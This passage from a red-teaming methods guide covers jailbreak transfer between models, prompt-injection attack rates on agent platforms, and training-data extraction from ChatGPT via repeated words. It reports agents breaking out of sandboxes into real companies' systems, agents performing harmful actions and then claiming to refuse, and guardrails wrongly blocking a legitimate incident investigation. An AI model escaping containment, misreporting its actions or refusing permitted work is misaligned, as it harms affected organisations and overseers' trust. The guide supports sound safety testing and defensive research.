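The filter prevents most of the failures, lowering the failure rate by 36 percentage points without the system prompt and by 33 points with it. The system prompt lowers the rate by only 4 points without the filter and 1 point with it. It may have no effect, since a 4-point difference between two separate groups of 200 prompts would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. Using the same prompts in every condition helps because the researchers can compare the results prompt by prompt.

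Running all four conditions may look wasteful, but a cheaper design can give the wrong answer. Suppose the results had been:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt off | 40% | 4% |
| System prompt on | 3% | 2% |

The filter and the system prompt are each enough to prevent most failures, so the failure rate jumps to 40% only when both are off. A team that started with both on and switched off one at a time would see the rate rise from 2% to only 3% or 4%, and might conclude that neither component matters much. The filter lowers the rate by 36 points without the system prompt and by 1 point with it. Statisticians call this 35-point difference an interaction.

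If the filter only checks finished replies, the researchers can generate one set of replies with the system prompt and one without, then apply the filter to the saved text. These two sets are enough to fill all four cells. Because the same replies are used with the filter on and off, random variation between replies can't affect that comparison. This doesn't work if the filter makes the model try again.

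The result applies to the researchers' own filter and stand-in, and the provider's filter may be weaker or its model may follow the system prompt more reliably. But the experiment suggests what to look for in the product's replies. If a filter is preventing the failure, replies may stop midway or be replaced by a standard message. If the system prompt is preventing it, the chatbot is more likely to explain in its own words that the emoji doesn't exist.

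### Isolating models that use tools

A model that can run code, send emails or browse the web can cause harm during a reproduction. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models in misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures in August and September.

Sometimes the problem is a network connection the testers left open. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville, reviews technical papers from Chinese AI companies that describe agents exploiting network access their sandboxes (closed-off test environments) already allowed, in some cases crashing internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly secure sandbox during cybersecurity tests and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

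The safest arrangement is a test machine with no route to the internet. Telling the model to stay offline isn't a substitute. Some tests need software from public archives, and *GLM-5.3* reports an evaluation that allowed connections only to essential sites of this kind, to prevent cheating. For isolation, a local copy of the required software is better, because public archives are live services that other people depend on.

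Researchers then replace the services the agent needs with simulated ones. For example, an email the agent sends goes to a program on the same isolated network. Passwords and access keys should be dummies that work only inside the simulation, so that leaking them does no harm. A dummy key that no legitimate task requires can also act as an alarm, because any attempt to use it shows that the agent has gone beyond its task.

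Monitoring has to run outside the sandbox, on a machine that the agent can't reach. Otherwise an agent that gains control of its environment could alter the log. The monitor should record network traffic and tool calls, and be able to stop the run. Before the first test, and after every change to the configuration, someone should run an ordinary script inside the sandbox to check whether it can connect to the outside, because the agent could use any connection that the script can make.

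Isolation also makes the reproduction easier to repeat, because a simulated website returns the same page until someone changes it, while the text on a live one may change between runs.

Researchers may also need an open-weight model to analyse an incident. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used such models to help investigate the break-in after the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it.

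### DTap, a simulated world for agents

Building copies of email and payment services takes a lot of work, so sharing them helps researchers. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a platform with more than 50 simulated environments, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to tools. The tools have the same names, descriptions and formats as those of the real services. Researchers can reset an environment to any saved state and replay an agent's actions, and the environment responds the same way each time.

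The platform's judges are programs that check the state of the simulated services after each run, for example whether money has left an account. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action and then refused, so a judge that read only the final message would have counted those runs as refusals.

An automated attacker had up to 10 attempts at each harmful goal against a substitute agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. The researchers selected successful attacks and replayed them unchanged on eight combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. There were 1,878 direct tasks, in which the user is the attacker, and 1,998 indirect tasks, in which an honest user's agent encounters hostile instructions from someone else, for instance in an email. The agents almost always refused when the researchers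 requested the harmful goals without an attack.

The table gives the share of attacks that fully achieved their goal on six of the eight combinations.

| Framework and model | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK with Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |
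| OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |

The two GPT-5.2 rows resemble part of a component experiment because they hold the model fixed and change the framework. Moving from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut the attack success rate by 11 percentage points for indirect attacks and 20 for direct ones. A red team that reproduces the model without its framework could therefore get the failure rate badly wrong. The three OpenClaw rows show that the model also affects the rate.

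The ranking of the agents is less reliable. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust, but they report a lower attack success rate for GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw under indirect attacks. They also selected attacks that beat GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, which may work better on similar agents and so make that framework look worse than its rivals. An attacker who adapted to each agent would probably do better against all of them. The simulated services behave identically in every run, but the models may not, so a replayed attack can have a different outcome.

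### The gpt-oss-20b challenge and the CAISI evaluations

In August 2025, OpenAI opened a public red-teaming challenge on gpt-oss-20b, one of its open-weight models, with a prize pool of $500,000. Reports had to be reproducible, which is reasonable for an open-weight model because a judge can download the same weights and rerun a finding without relying on the submitter's description. The challenge tested the model alone, so a failure on gpt-oss-20b may not occur in ChatGPT. OpenAI also can't fix the failure in copies people have already downloaded.

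CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models are the best-documented example of government testers running such models themselves. According to its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, rather than using the developers' APIs or other companies' hosting services. For GLM-5.2, it chose the version with 8-bit weights, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers, and used Z.ai's recommended settings.

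CAISI checked the installation by reproducing the developer's published scores on two benchmarks of science and maths questions. It did the same for DeepSeek V4 Pro with one science benchmark (CAISI, 2026). This is a sensible test for serious errors, but it is less informative about refusals, since a missing line in the system prompt might leave science scores unchanged and still affect how the model handles a harmful request.

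Running a model's weights locally can help show whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the developer's service. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 release from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as US models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that CAISI ran the weights locally, so this behaviour appears to come from the model itself and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. The NIST release also reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models.

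For jailbreaks, though, the missing service makes the comparison harder to interpret. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the safeguards of US models in their public configuration, including filters. It tested the Chinese models without additional filters, as someone would run them after downloading the weights. That is a fair comparison for a company choosing between a US API and its own copy of GLM-5.2. It doesn't show whether Z.ai's training produces refusals less reliably than OpenAI's, because the filters may account for part of the gap. It also doesn't show how often Z.ai's hosted product fails, since Z.ai may add filters or instructions. CAISI warns that tests through an API could give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

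Testers who have to rely on a hosted model may also be unable to run all their tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the deadline that the model's developer, Moonshot AI, had set for releasing the weights. Because of the way the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on a single benchmark and has a wider confidence interval than their estimates for other models.

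The same assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on that benchmark, ExploitBench, while CAISI's report from two weeks earlier gives 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. Both publications use the same names for the benchmark and the model. The difference may come from the set-up, the scoring or the runs, and a reader would need the full configuration of both tests to find out. CAISI continued the series with an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

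A team that wants to know what Z.ai's service adds to a model would first have to check that the API is running the same weights as the team's local copy. It could then send the same prompts to both, with the same settings. If the API refuses more often, the extra refusals may come from filters or instructions on Z.ai's side.

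## When a failure carries over from one model to another

A red team that has reproduced a failure on an open-weight model still has to find out how much it can learn about the product from that result. A failure transfers if the same input, or the same kind of input, also causes it in a second model. The team may take a prompt that caused the failure in the product and try it on the open-weight model, or do the reverse.

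In 2023, researchers used the GCG method to optimise jailbreaks on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites success rates for these prompts of over 45% on Claude-1 and GPT-4, and over 85% on GPT-3.5. Later attempts at transfer were less successful. Angell and colleagues call transfer inconsistent and unpredictable, especially when the target has had a lot of safety training. They cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, a 2024 paper by Meade and colleagues, and a paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, who failed to find image jailbreaks that transfer between models that read both images and text.

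### Strength and similarity

Angell and colleagues looked for what makes transfer predictable. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 known jailbreak techniques to make 10,329 inputs, then sampled ten answers to each input from every model, about two million in all. The automated judge StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

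For any two models, they asked whether inputs that work well on one (the source) also work on the other (the target). An input's strength on a model, *μ*, is the mean of its ten scores on that model. The input succeeds if the highest of the ten, *δ*, is at least 0.5.

They then measured how well strength on the source predicts success on the target, using a statistic called AUROC. Pick at random one input that succeeded on the target and one that didn't. AUROC is the chance that the successful one was stronger on the source:

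AUROC = P(*μ* of the successful input > *μ* of the unsuccessful input)

A value of 0.5 means that an input's strength on the source does not predict whether it succeeds on the target. A value of 1 means that every input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than every input that failed. The researchers averaged the values for the two directions of transfer.

They also needed a measure of how similar two models are. Comparing internal vectors directly doesn't work, because models of different sizes have vectors of different lengths. Their measure instead compares which texts each model treats as alike:

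1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions.
2. For each instruction, record the model's internal vector at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers.
3. Find the 100 other instructions whose vectors are closest, and draw an arrow to each of them. All the arrows together form the model's nearest-neighbour graph, *G*.
4. Count the arrows that appear in both models' graphs, and divide by the number that appear in at least one.

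similarity = |*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂| / |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂|

A similarity of 0.28 means the models agree on about 44 of the 100 neighbours on average, and 0.42 means about 59. Two models that picked neighbours at random would agree on about one. The researchers used harmless instructions so that refusals couldn't affect the comparison.

A jailbreak's strength on the source model tended to predict its success on the target model better when the two models were more similar. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer. The trend was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. A red team whose stand-in is very similar to its target can therefore expect the stand-in's strongest jailbreaks to be among the strongest on the target too. If the similarity is low, the team can't conclude much either way.

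The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose the layer at four fifths depth because it predicted transfer best, which makes the measure look somewhat better than it would on new models. The 20 models form only 190 pairs, and some models are closely related, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which probably share safety training as well as ways of representing text. The judge, StrongREJECT, may also make mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people disagreed with most of its flags. If it wrongly flags the same kind of reply from two models, the shared error looks like transfer.

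### Distilled stand-ins

If similar models share weaknesses, a team could try to make its stand-in more like the target. Angell and colleagues did this by distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). Papernot and colleagues had earlier used a related method, training substitute classifiers on the labels that online services returned.

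Each teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions, and its student trained on the answers in a single pass. The researchers added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests to this data, because further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data is harmless. They never sent the teachers a harmful request during this training.

They ran three such experiments, each with a teacher and a student from different families. When Qwen2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. When Qwen2.5 7B imitated Llama 3.1 8B, and when Llama 3.2 3B imitated Qwen2.5 7B, the similarity of each pair rose by between 0.10 and 0.12. Most of the change came early in training. Distillation within a family hardly changed the similarity, perhaps because such models already share training data or learned from the same larger model.

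To see whether jailbreaks now transferred better, the researchers took the inputs whose strength on the student was at least *τ* and averaged their success on the teacher:

transfer score = average *δ* on the teacher, over inputs with *μ* ≥ *τ* on the student

The score rose for every pair at every threshold *τ* tested, from 0.5 to 0.9. Jailbreaks optimised on the distilled students also transferred better than those optimised on the original students.

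Angell and colleagues conclude that greater similarity causes better transfer, a view reflected in the title of a later version of their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. The experiments support this conclusion, but another explanation is possible. The added refusals may have made the students harder to break, so that only the most broadly effective jailbreaks still passed the threshold. Those jailbreaks would work better on the teacher even if the student had not become more similar to it. Training a second student on a third model's answers would help distinguish the two explanations. The transfer scores also didn't follow the similarity curves closely during training. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

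A distilled model could still be a better stand-in than an unrelated off-the-shelf model, but building one takes tens of thousands of queries, and the provider's terms may not allow it. Angell and colleagues recommend that developers add classifiers outside the model, because safety training alone can't protect a product if its harmless answers are enough to build a model that shares its weaknesses.

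### Comparing models by their answers

The similarity measure requires the internal vectors of both models, and providers of closed models don't give them out. The researchers could check that distillation had raised similarity because the teachers in their experiments were open-weight models, but a team that distilled a closed chatbot would not be able to check this.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compare models using only their answers:

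1. Send the same *m* test prompts, or probes, to every model.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
3. Average the vectors for each model and probe. If *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* are the averages of two models for probe *j*, the distance between the models is √((‖*a*₁ − *b*₁‖² + … + ‖*aₘ* − *bₘ*‖²)/*m*).
4. Place all the models as points in a space of eight dimensions, so that the distances between points match the measured ones as closely as possible.
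5. Predict a new model's attack success rate from its position among models whose rates are already known.

They applied this to 82 models from 24 providers, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a pool of 2,622 probes. For the predictions, they used 79 of the models and repeatedly split them at random into 50 with known rates and 29 whose rates they predicted.

One task was to identify the most susceptible quarter of the models. The researchers scored this with AUPRC, which rewards finding those models without false alarms. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.25. The best results came from combining a model's position with the share of probes that succeeded on it. This combination scored 0.84 with 10 probes and 0.94 with 50.

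Most of that accuracy at 50 probes comes from direct measurement. The combination's average error was only 0.3 percentage points smaller than that of direct measurement alone, so a red team that can send 50 prompts can simply count the failures. Position helps when queries are very scarce. With five probes, position alone scored 0.67 and direct measurement 0.59. These figures come from a crude judge that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, although its rates correlated well (0.86) with those of a language-model judge.

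Harmless probes worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. This could help outside testers, since a provider is less likely to restrict an account that asks harmless questions.

The method predicts how susceptible a model is overall, but not whether a particular jailbreak will transfer from one model to another, which is usually what a red team needs to know. The closest evidence is an experiment on defences. For each of 23 models, Helm and colleagues found the example refusal that most reduced successful attacks when placed before each request. They then tried these defences on other models. A defence from the model with the most similar answers reduced the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one from another model by the same provider. With the language-model judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Similar answers may therefore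 be a slightly better guide to choosing a stand-in than a shared developer, but Helm and colleagues didn't test whether this holds for jailbreaks.

### Pattern and level

Two models can fail on the same topics at very different rates. Suppose a chatbot fails on 4% of questions about missing sea-animal emojis and 1% of questions about missing food emojis, while the stand-in fails on 40% and 10%. The pattern is the same, but the stand-in's failure rates are ten times as high. Angell and colleagues used AUROC, which depends only on the order of the inputs, so they measured whether the pattern carries over. Helm and colleagues predicted the failure rates themselves.

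*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tests whether a pattern found in open-weight models also appears in closed ones. The study covers seven domains of harm with 20 scenarios each. Every scenario has two versions, one asking the model to analyse the harm and one asking for help committing it. Bugaud gave each version three times to each of five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters, for a total of 4,200 interactions. The requests were direct and used no jailbreaks.

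Bugaud then gave the same scenarios to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and three Claude models through the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and scored 4,163 responses. The table shows how often the models gave substantive help when asked to commit the harm.

| Domain | Five open-weight models | Five closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Science fraud | 69.7% | 16.4% |
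| Labour | 49.7% | 3.7% |
| Elections | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 0.0% |

The closed models complied much less often, but surveillance and science fraud again had the highest rates. The top two domains swap places, and the rank correlation between the two sets of rates is about 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. Bugaud therefore slightly overstates the match in calling the pattern identical in shape. The closed models' pattern also comes almost entirely from the two GPT models. The three Claude models together gave substantive help in only about 9 of some 1,260 replies, too few to show any pattern.

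Access through Copilot further complicates the comparison because the responses reflect GitHub's instructions and filters as well as the models. A coding assistant may decline requests because they are unrelated to programming. Some of GPT-5.2's results cover only 4 of the 20 scenarios because a filter rejected the rest. Two automated judges agreed closely on a sample of the open-weight replies, but no person checked their verdicts.

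Bugaud also broke down the variation in the open-weight models' results, which gives a rough idea of how well one model's results predict another's. Domain accounts for 36% of the variation and the choice of scenario within a domain for 26%. These parts are common to all five models, so a stand-in can help to predict them. Differences in the models' overall failure rates account for 15%. The remaining 24% is specific to particular combinations of model and scenario. Some of that is probably chance, since each combination got only three replies, but a stand-in would get the rest wrong even after a correction for its higher failure rate.

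A matching pattern doesn't show that the models fail for the same reason. Bugaud lists five possible explanations, including that models react to particular words and that they refuse more readily when a harm has its own criminal law. The study didn't test these explanations, and several could produce the same order in both groups.

In a larger study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. The median violation rate also differed widely there, at 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 proprietary ones.

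These medians don't show how much safer a model becomes by being closed, because the two groups differ in other ways. The open-weight group included models with as few as 600 million parameters and 14 models specialised for medicine. Among open-weight models, larger and newer ones did better. The violation rate was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale), and about 13 points lower for each standard deviation later in release date. An old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception among the closed models, violating the rules 93.3% of the time.

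Even with the same weights, failure rates can vary widely with the system prompt. Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 system prompts and recorded attack success rates from 22.1% to 79.6%. A team that has a product's exact weights but doesn't know its system prompt could still be far off in estimating its failure rate. An open-weight stand-in is therefore most useful for deciding which topics and kinds of prompt to try, and the team has to measure the rate on the product itself.

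### Why a failure may not carry over

The target may have learned to refuse requests that the stand-in accepts. In the robot test, Claude models had a mean violation rate of 13.5%, compared with 80.7% for Llama models. Using a closely related model as the stand-in doesn't fully solve this problem. When Nakao and Takemoto compared the 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts, the medical model had a lower violation rate in only seven of the 14 pairs.

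Training the same way twice doesn't produce the same weaknesses either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares 150 models with OLMo-2 1B, a small model that the research institute Ai2 released. The average correlation with the released model, after a correction, was 0.636, where 1 is a perfect match. The 12 models for which the paper lists averages were about twice as vulnerable to adversarial requests as the released one. The paper also measures how well the most effective tenth of prompts on one model work on another. Pairs with the same training recipe averaged 0.931 on this measure and pairs with different recipes averaged 0.918, so sharing a recipe made little difference.

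Safeguards around the target can also hide a failure that its model shares with the stand-in. A filter that blocks the jailbreak protects users from that prompt while it stays in place, but researchers still don't know whether the two models share a weakness.

Some attacks fail to transfer because of where they act. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input, such as its text or pixels, from attacks on its internal representations. All models of the same kind accept the same inputs, but each arranges its internal vectors differently. The paper proves for a simple case that two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still differ so much inside that an attack on the internals of one doesn't work on the other. In experiments, attacks on internal representations jailbroke the language models they were built for but failed on others. Between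 models that read images, such attacks could transfer when the models' internal geometries were similar enough. A red team that causes a failure by editing an open-weight model's activations therefore still needs to find an ordinary input with the same effect before it can test the deployed model.

A single try sometimes misses a failure that the model has. For nearly one in five prompts in Angell and colleagues' data, the ten answers received scores ranging from the lowest possible to the highest.

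Finally, a stand-in may be too weak to show the target's failure. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill and the test. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. AISI found a lag of 4–7 months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months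 on those with private data. Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models if the test questions end up in the training data.

These estimates compare the best models on each side. Researchers often use much smaller stand-ins because they have to fit the model on their own hardware and run it thousands of times. The gap in an actual experiment can therefore be far wider than a few months.

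How much it matters that a stand-in is weaker than the deployed model depends on the kind of failure. In a test for unauthorized network break-ins, a weak stand-in would look safe because it lacks the skill to break in. But smaller and older models often refuse harmful requests less reliably, so even a very small model can be enough to show a failure to refuse. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* gives an example of a jailbreak made for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that also drew an unsafe reply from a model with 125 million.

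### How much a result on the stand-in reveals

Suppose a team runs the same 1,000 prompts on a stand-in and on the target (all numbers in this example are invented).

| | Target fails | Target passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in fails | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Stand-in passes | 40 | 660 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The target fails on 10% of all prompts. It fails on 60 of the 300 prompts where the stand-in fails (20%) and on 40 of the 700 where the stand-in passes (5.7%). A failure on the stand-in therefore doubles the probability that the target fails, from 10% to 20%, but the target still passes on four out of five prompts where the stand-in fails.

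The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(stand-in fails | target fails) / P(stand-in fails | target passes)

In the example, the odds that a prompt breaks the target are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, before the stand-in is tested. The stand-in fails on 60% of the prompts that break the target and on 26.7% of those that don't. A stand-in failure therefore multiplies the odds by 60/26.7, or about 2.25. The new odds are 1 to 4, which is the 20% probability in the table.

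The denominator, the stand-in's failure rate on all prompts, is easy to forget. A team might report that its stand-in reproduces 60% of the target's failures, but if the stand-in fails on 30% of all prompts, it would reproduce 30% of those failures by chance. A stand-in that failed on every prompt would reproduce all of them and provide no information. This is a problem when open-weight models fail as often as they did in the robot test. A stand-in with a violation rate of 72.8% would reproduce nearly three quarters of any target's failures by chance.

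A pass on the stand-in is weak evidence that the target is safe. In the table, it lowers the probability of a target failure only from 10% to 5.7%, and 40 of the target's 100 failures came from prompts the stand-in passed. If the team had sent the target only the 300 prompts the stand-in failed, it would have missed all 40 without knowing it. To estimate how many failures it is missing, a team also has to send the target a random sample of the prompts the stand-in passed.

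If the stand-in lacks the necessary skill, a pass is even weaker evidence that the target will pass. Suppose the target fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and the stand-in fails on 5 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900. A failure by the stand-in is quite informative, because the target fails on 5 of those 15 prompts. But the target also fails on 95 of the 985 prompts that the stand-in passes, or 9.6%, which is almost the same as its 10% failure rate across all the prompts.

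The same caution applies when a jailbreak works on the stand-in but the target refuses it. If the target refuses ten times out of ten, its failure rate on that exact prompt could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Ten refusals of one prompt are also weak evidence about other wordings. A tester who reworded the prompt after each refusal, instead of replaying it unchanged as in the DTap tests, might still find a version that works.

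## A case followed from symptom to mechanism: repeated words and leaked training data

In July 2023, researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word over and over could make it print passages from its training data, including a stranger's email signature. Other researchers later found a cause for the breakdown in repetition inside open-weight models. The case covers most of the loop from a deployed model to a stand-in and back. It also shows how inferences from the stand-in to the deployed model can fall short, because the open-weight models reproduce the breakdown but hardly ever leak training data.

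### Calibrating the test on open models

Anyone looking for leaked training data has to decide how to prompt the model and how to recognise training data in its output. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation by where the prompt comes from. Gen(*p*) is the model's output for a prompt *p*.

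- A training passage *x* is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt *p* such that Gen(*p*) = *x*.
- A training passage *x* is discoverably memorised if the training data contain *p* followed directly by *x*, and Gen(*p*) = *x*.

Suppose a model was trained on a ferry timetable. If it completes the timetable when given the first half, the second half is discoverably memorised. If a stranger types a few unrelated words and gets the timetable, the timetable is extractably memorised. The first test is easier to run but requires the training data, while the second is closer to what an attacker could do.

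Before 2023, the two tests gave very different results. Many models discoverably memorised about 1% of their training data, while the best-known extraction attack, on OpenAI's GPT-2, had verifiably recovered about 0.00001%. Either the attack produced very little training data, or it produced plenty and the researchers missed most of it because they checked the outputs by hand with Google searches.

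To find out which, Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on nine models from the GPT-Neo, Pythia and RedPajama families, whose training data are public. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had written a billion tokens. They counted an output as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared verbatim in the training data. They chose this threshold by checking news articles written after the datasets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, the articles shared no stretch longer than 25 tokens with the datasets, so they doubled that length to be safe.

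Searching the whole dataset for every output would take far too long, so the researchers built a suffix array, a list of every position in the dataset, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can find a passage by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. For a trillion tokens, that takes about 40 steps.

Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the tokens the models wrote belonged to memorised passages. Each model produced between several hundred thousand and nearly three million different 50-token sequences from its training data. The old attack had therefore extracted much more training data than anyone had been able to verify.

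Because the training data was public, the researchers could also see what each test misses. They compared the two tests on GPT-Neo 6B, using sequences from an earlier study.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

After several hundred billion tokens of output, random prompting had recovered only 36% of the discoverably memorised sequences. It had also recovered 618 sequences that the test for discoverable memorisation missed, probably because that test checked only the model's most likely continuation. The researchers needed the training data to count what each test missed.

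### ChatGPT and the repeated word

The deployed target was gpt-3.5-turbo, the API version of ChatGPT. A chat model is harder to test because its chat template makes it start a reply instead of continuing the user's text. Nasr and colleagues adapted their random prompts to the chat format and collected 50 million tokens, of which 0.02% belonged to memorised passages. This was the lowest rate of any model in the study. The rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model without the conversational training, was 0.85%.

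ChatGPT leaked training data when the researchers asked it to repeat a word indefinitely, so a red team that stopped at the earlier tests could have wrongly reported that it hardly leaks. It often repeated the word several hundred times and then diverged, meaning that it stopped repeating the word and wrote something unrelated. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from web pages, novels, code and research papers. The longest copied passage was over 4,000 characters. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

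The team recovered over 10,000 different training examples with $200 of queries. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) put the count at 27,171 in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a peer-reviewed successor to the first paper. Memorised text made up roughly 3% of tokens, about 150 times the rate with the random prompts.

It is hard to say how much more a larger budget would have recovered. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark *N* fish, release them, later catch *K* fish, count the number *L* that carry a mark, and estimate the total as *NK*/*L*. This method assumes that all fish are equally easy to catch, but some memorised passages come up far more often than others. The same few passages would keep returning, so *L* would be too high and the estimate too low.

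Nasr and colleagues instead used a Good–Turing estimator, which uses the frequencies seen so far to predict how likely the next extracted sequence is to be new. It gave a lower bound of 1.5 million different memorised 50-token sequences for ChatGPT. The true number may be much larger, since the estimate for GPT-Neo 6B stabilised only after 500 million extracted examples. If ChatGPT followed the same curve as GPT-Neo, it would have memorised hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This extrapolation is very uncertain, because the researchers had far too few examples from ChatGPT to check the curve.

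### Verifying matches without OpenAI's data

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers could not check ChatGPT's outputs against it. Instead, they combined four public datasets (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into nine terabytes of mostly web text and searched it for the outputs, using the same 50-token rule. If a long and varied passage appears word for word in both an output and the datasets, a coincidence is very unlikely, and the model probably saw the passage in training. Some of the recovered strings were random identifiers, such as a bitcoin address, that no model could plausibly guess.

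A failed search is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI may have trained on text that the nine terabytes don't include. To estimate how much the search missed, the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150 on the web, while the automatic search had found 70, so the published counts are probably too low.

They also ran a check that didn't depend on the web. They took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had leaked, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly. Given the same beginnings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%.

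The second figure is strong evidence that the passages were training data, because a model can't complete hundreds of passages word for word if it wasn't trained on them. It also suggests that both models had memorised the passages in pre-training, before OpenAI fine-tuned each model differently. The first figure should concern anyone who tests chat models from outside, because a standard test for discoverable memorisation would have missed over 90% of the passages that ChatGPT was known to have memorised.

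### Attention sinks

Nasr and colleagues could only guess why repetition had this effect. Developers usually join many documents into one long training text, with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. The researchers suspected that a long repetition acts like this marker, so the model ignores the earlier conversation and writes as if starting a new document.

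The researchers couldn't look inside ChatGPT, so they studied Meta's LLaMA 7B instead, which also diverges. In its last layer, an internal vector of the repeated token became more and more similar to that of the marker that opens every text. Random text did not have this effect. The result fitted their guess, but it didn't show what caused the similarity.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the network responsible, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Their explanation depends on attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different tokens.

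An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's internal state, called the query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v*. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, including its own, and turns the results into weights:

weight on token *j* = exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*) / (sum of exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*) over all tokens *i* so far)

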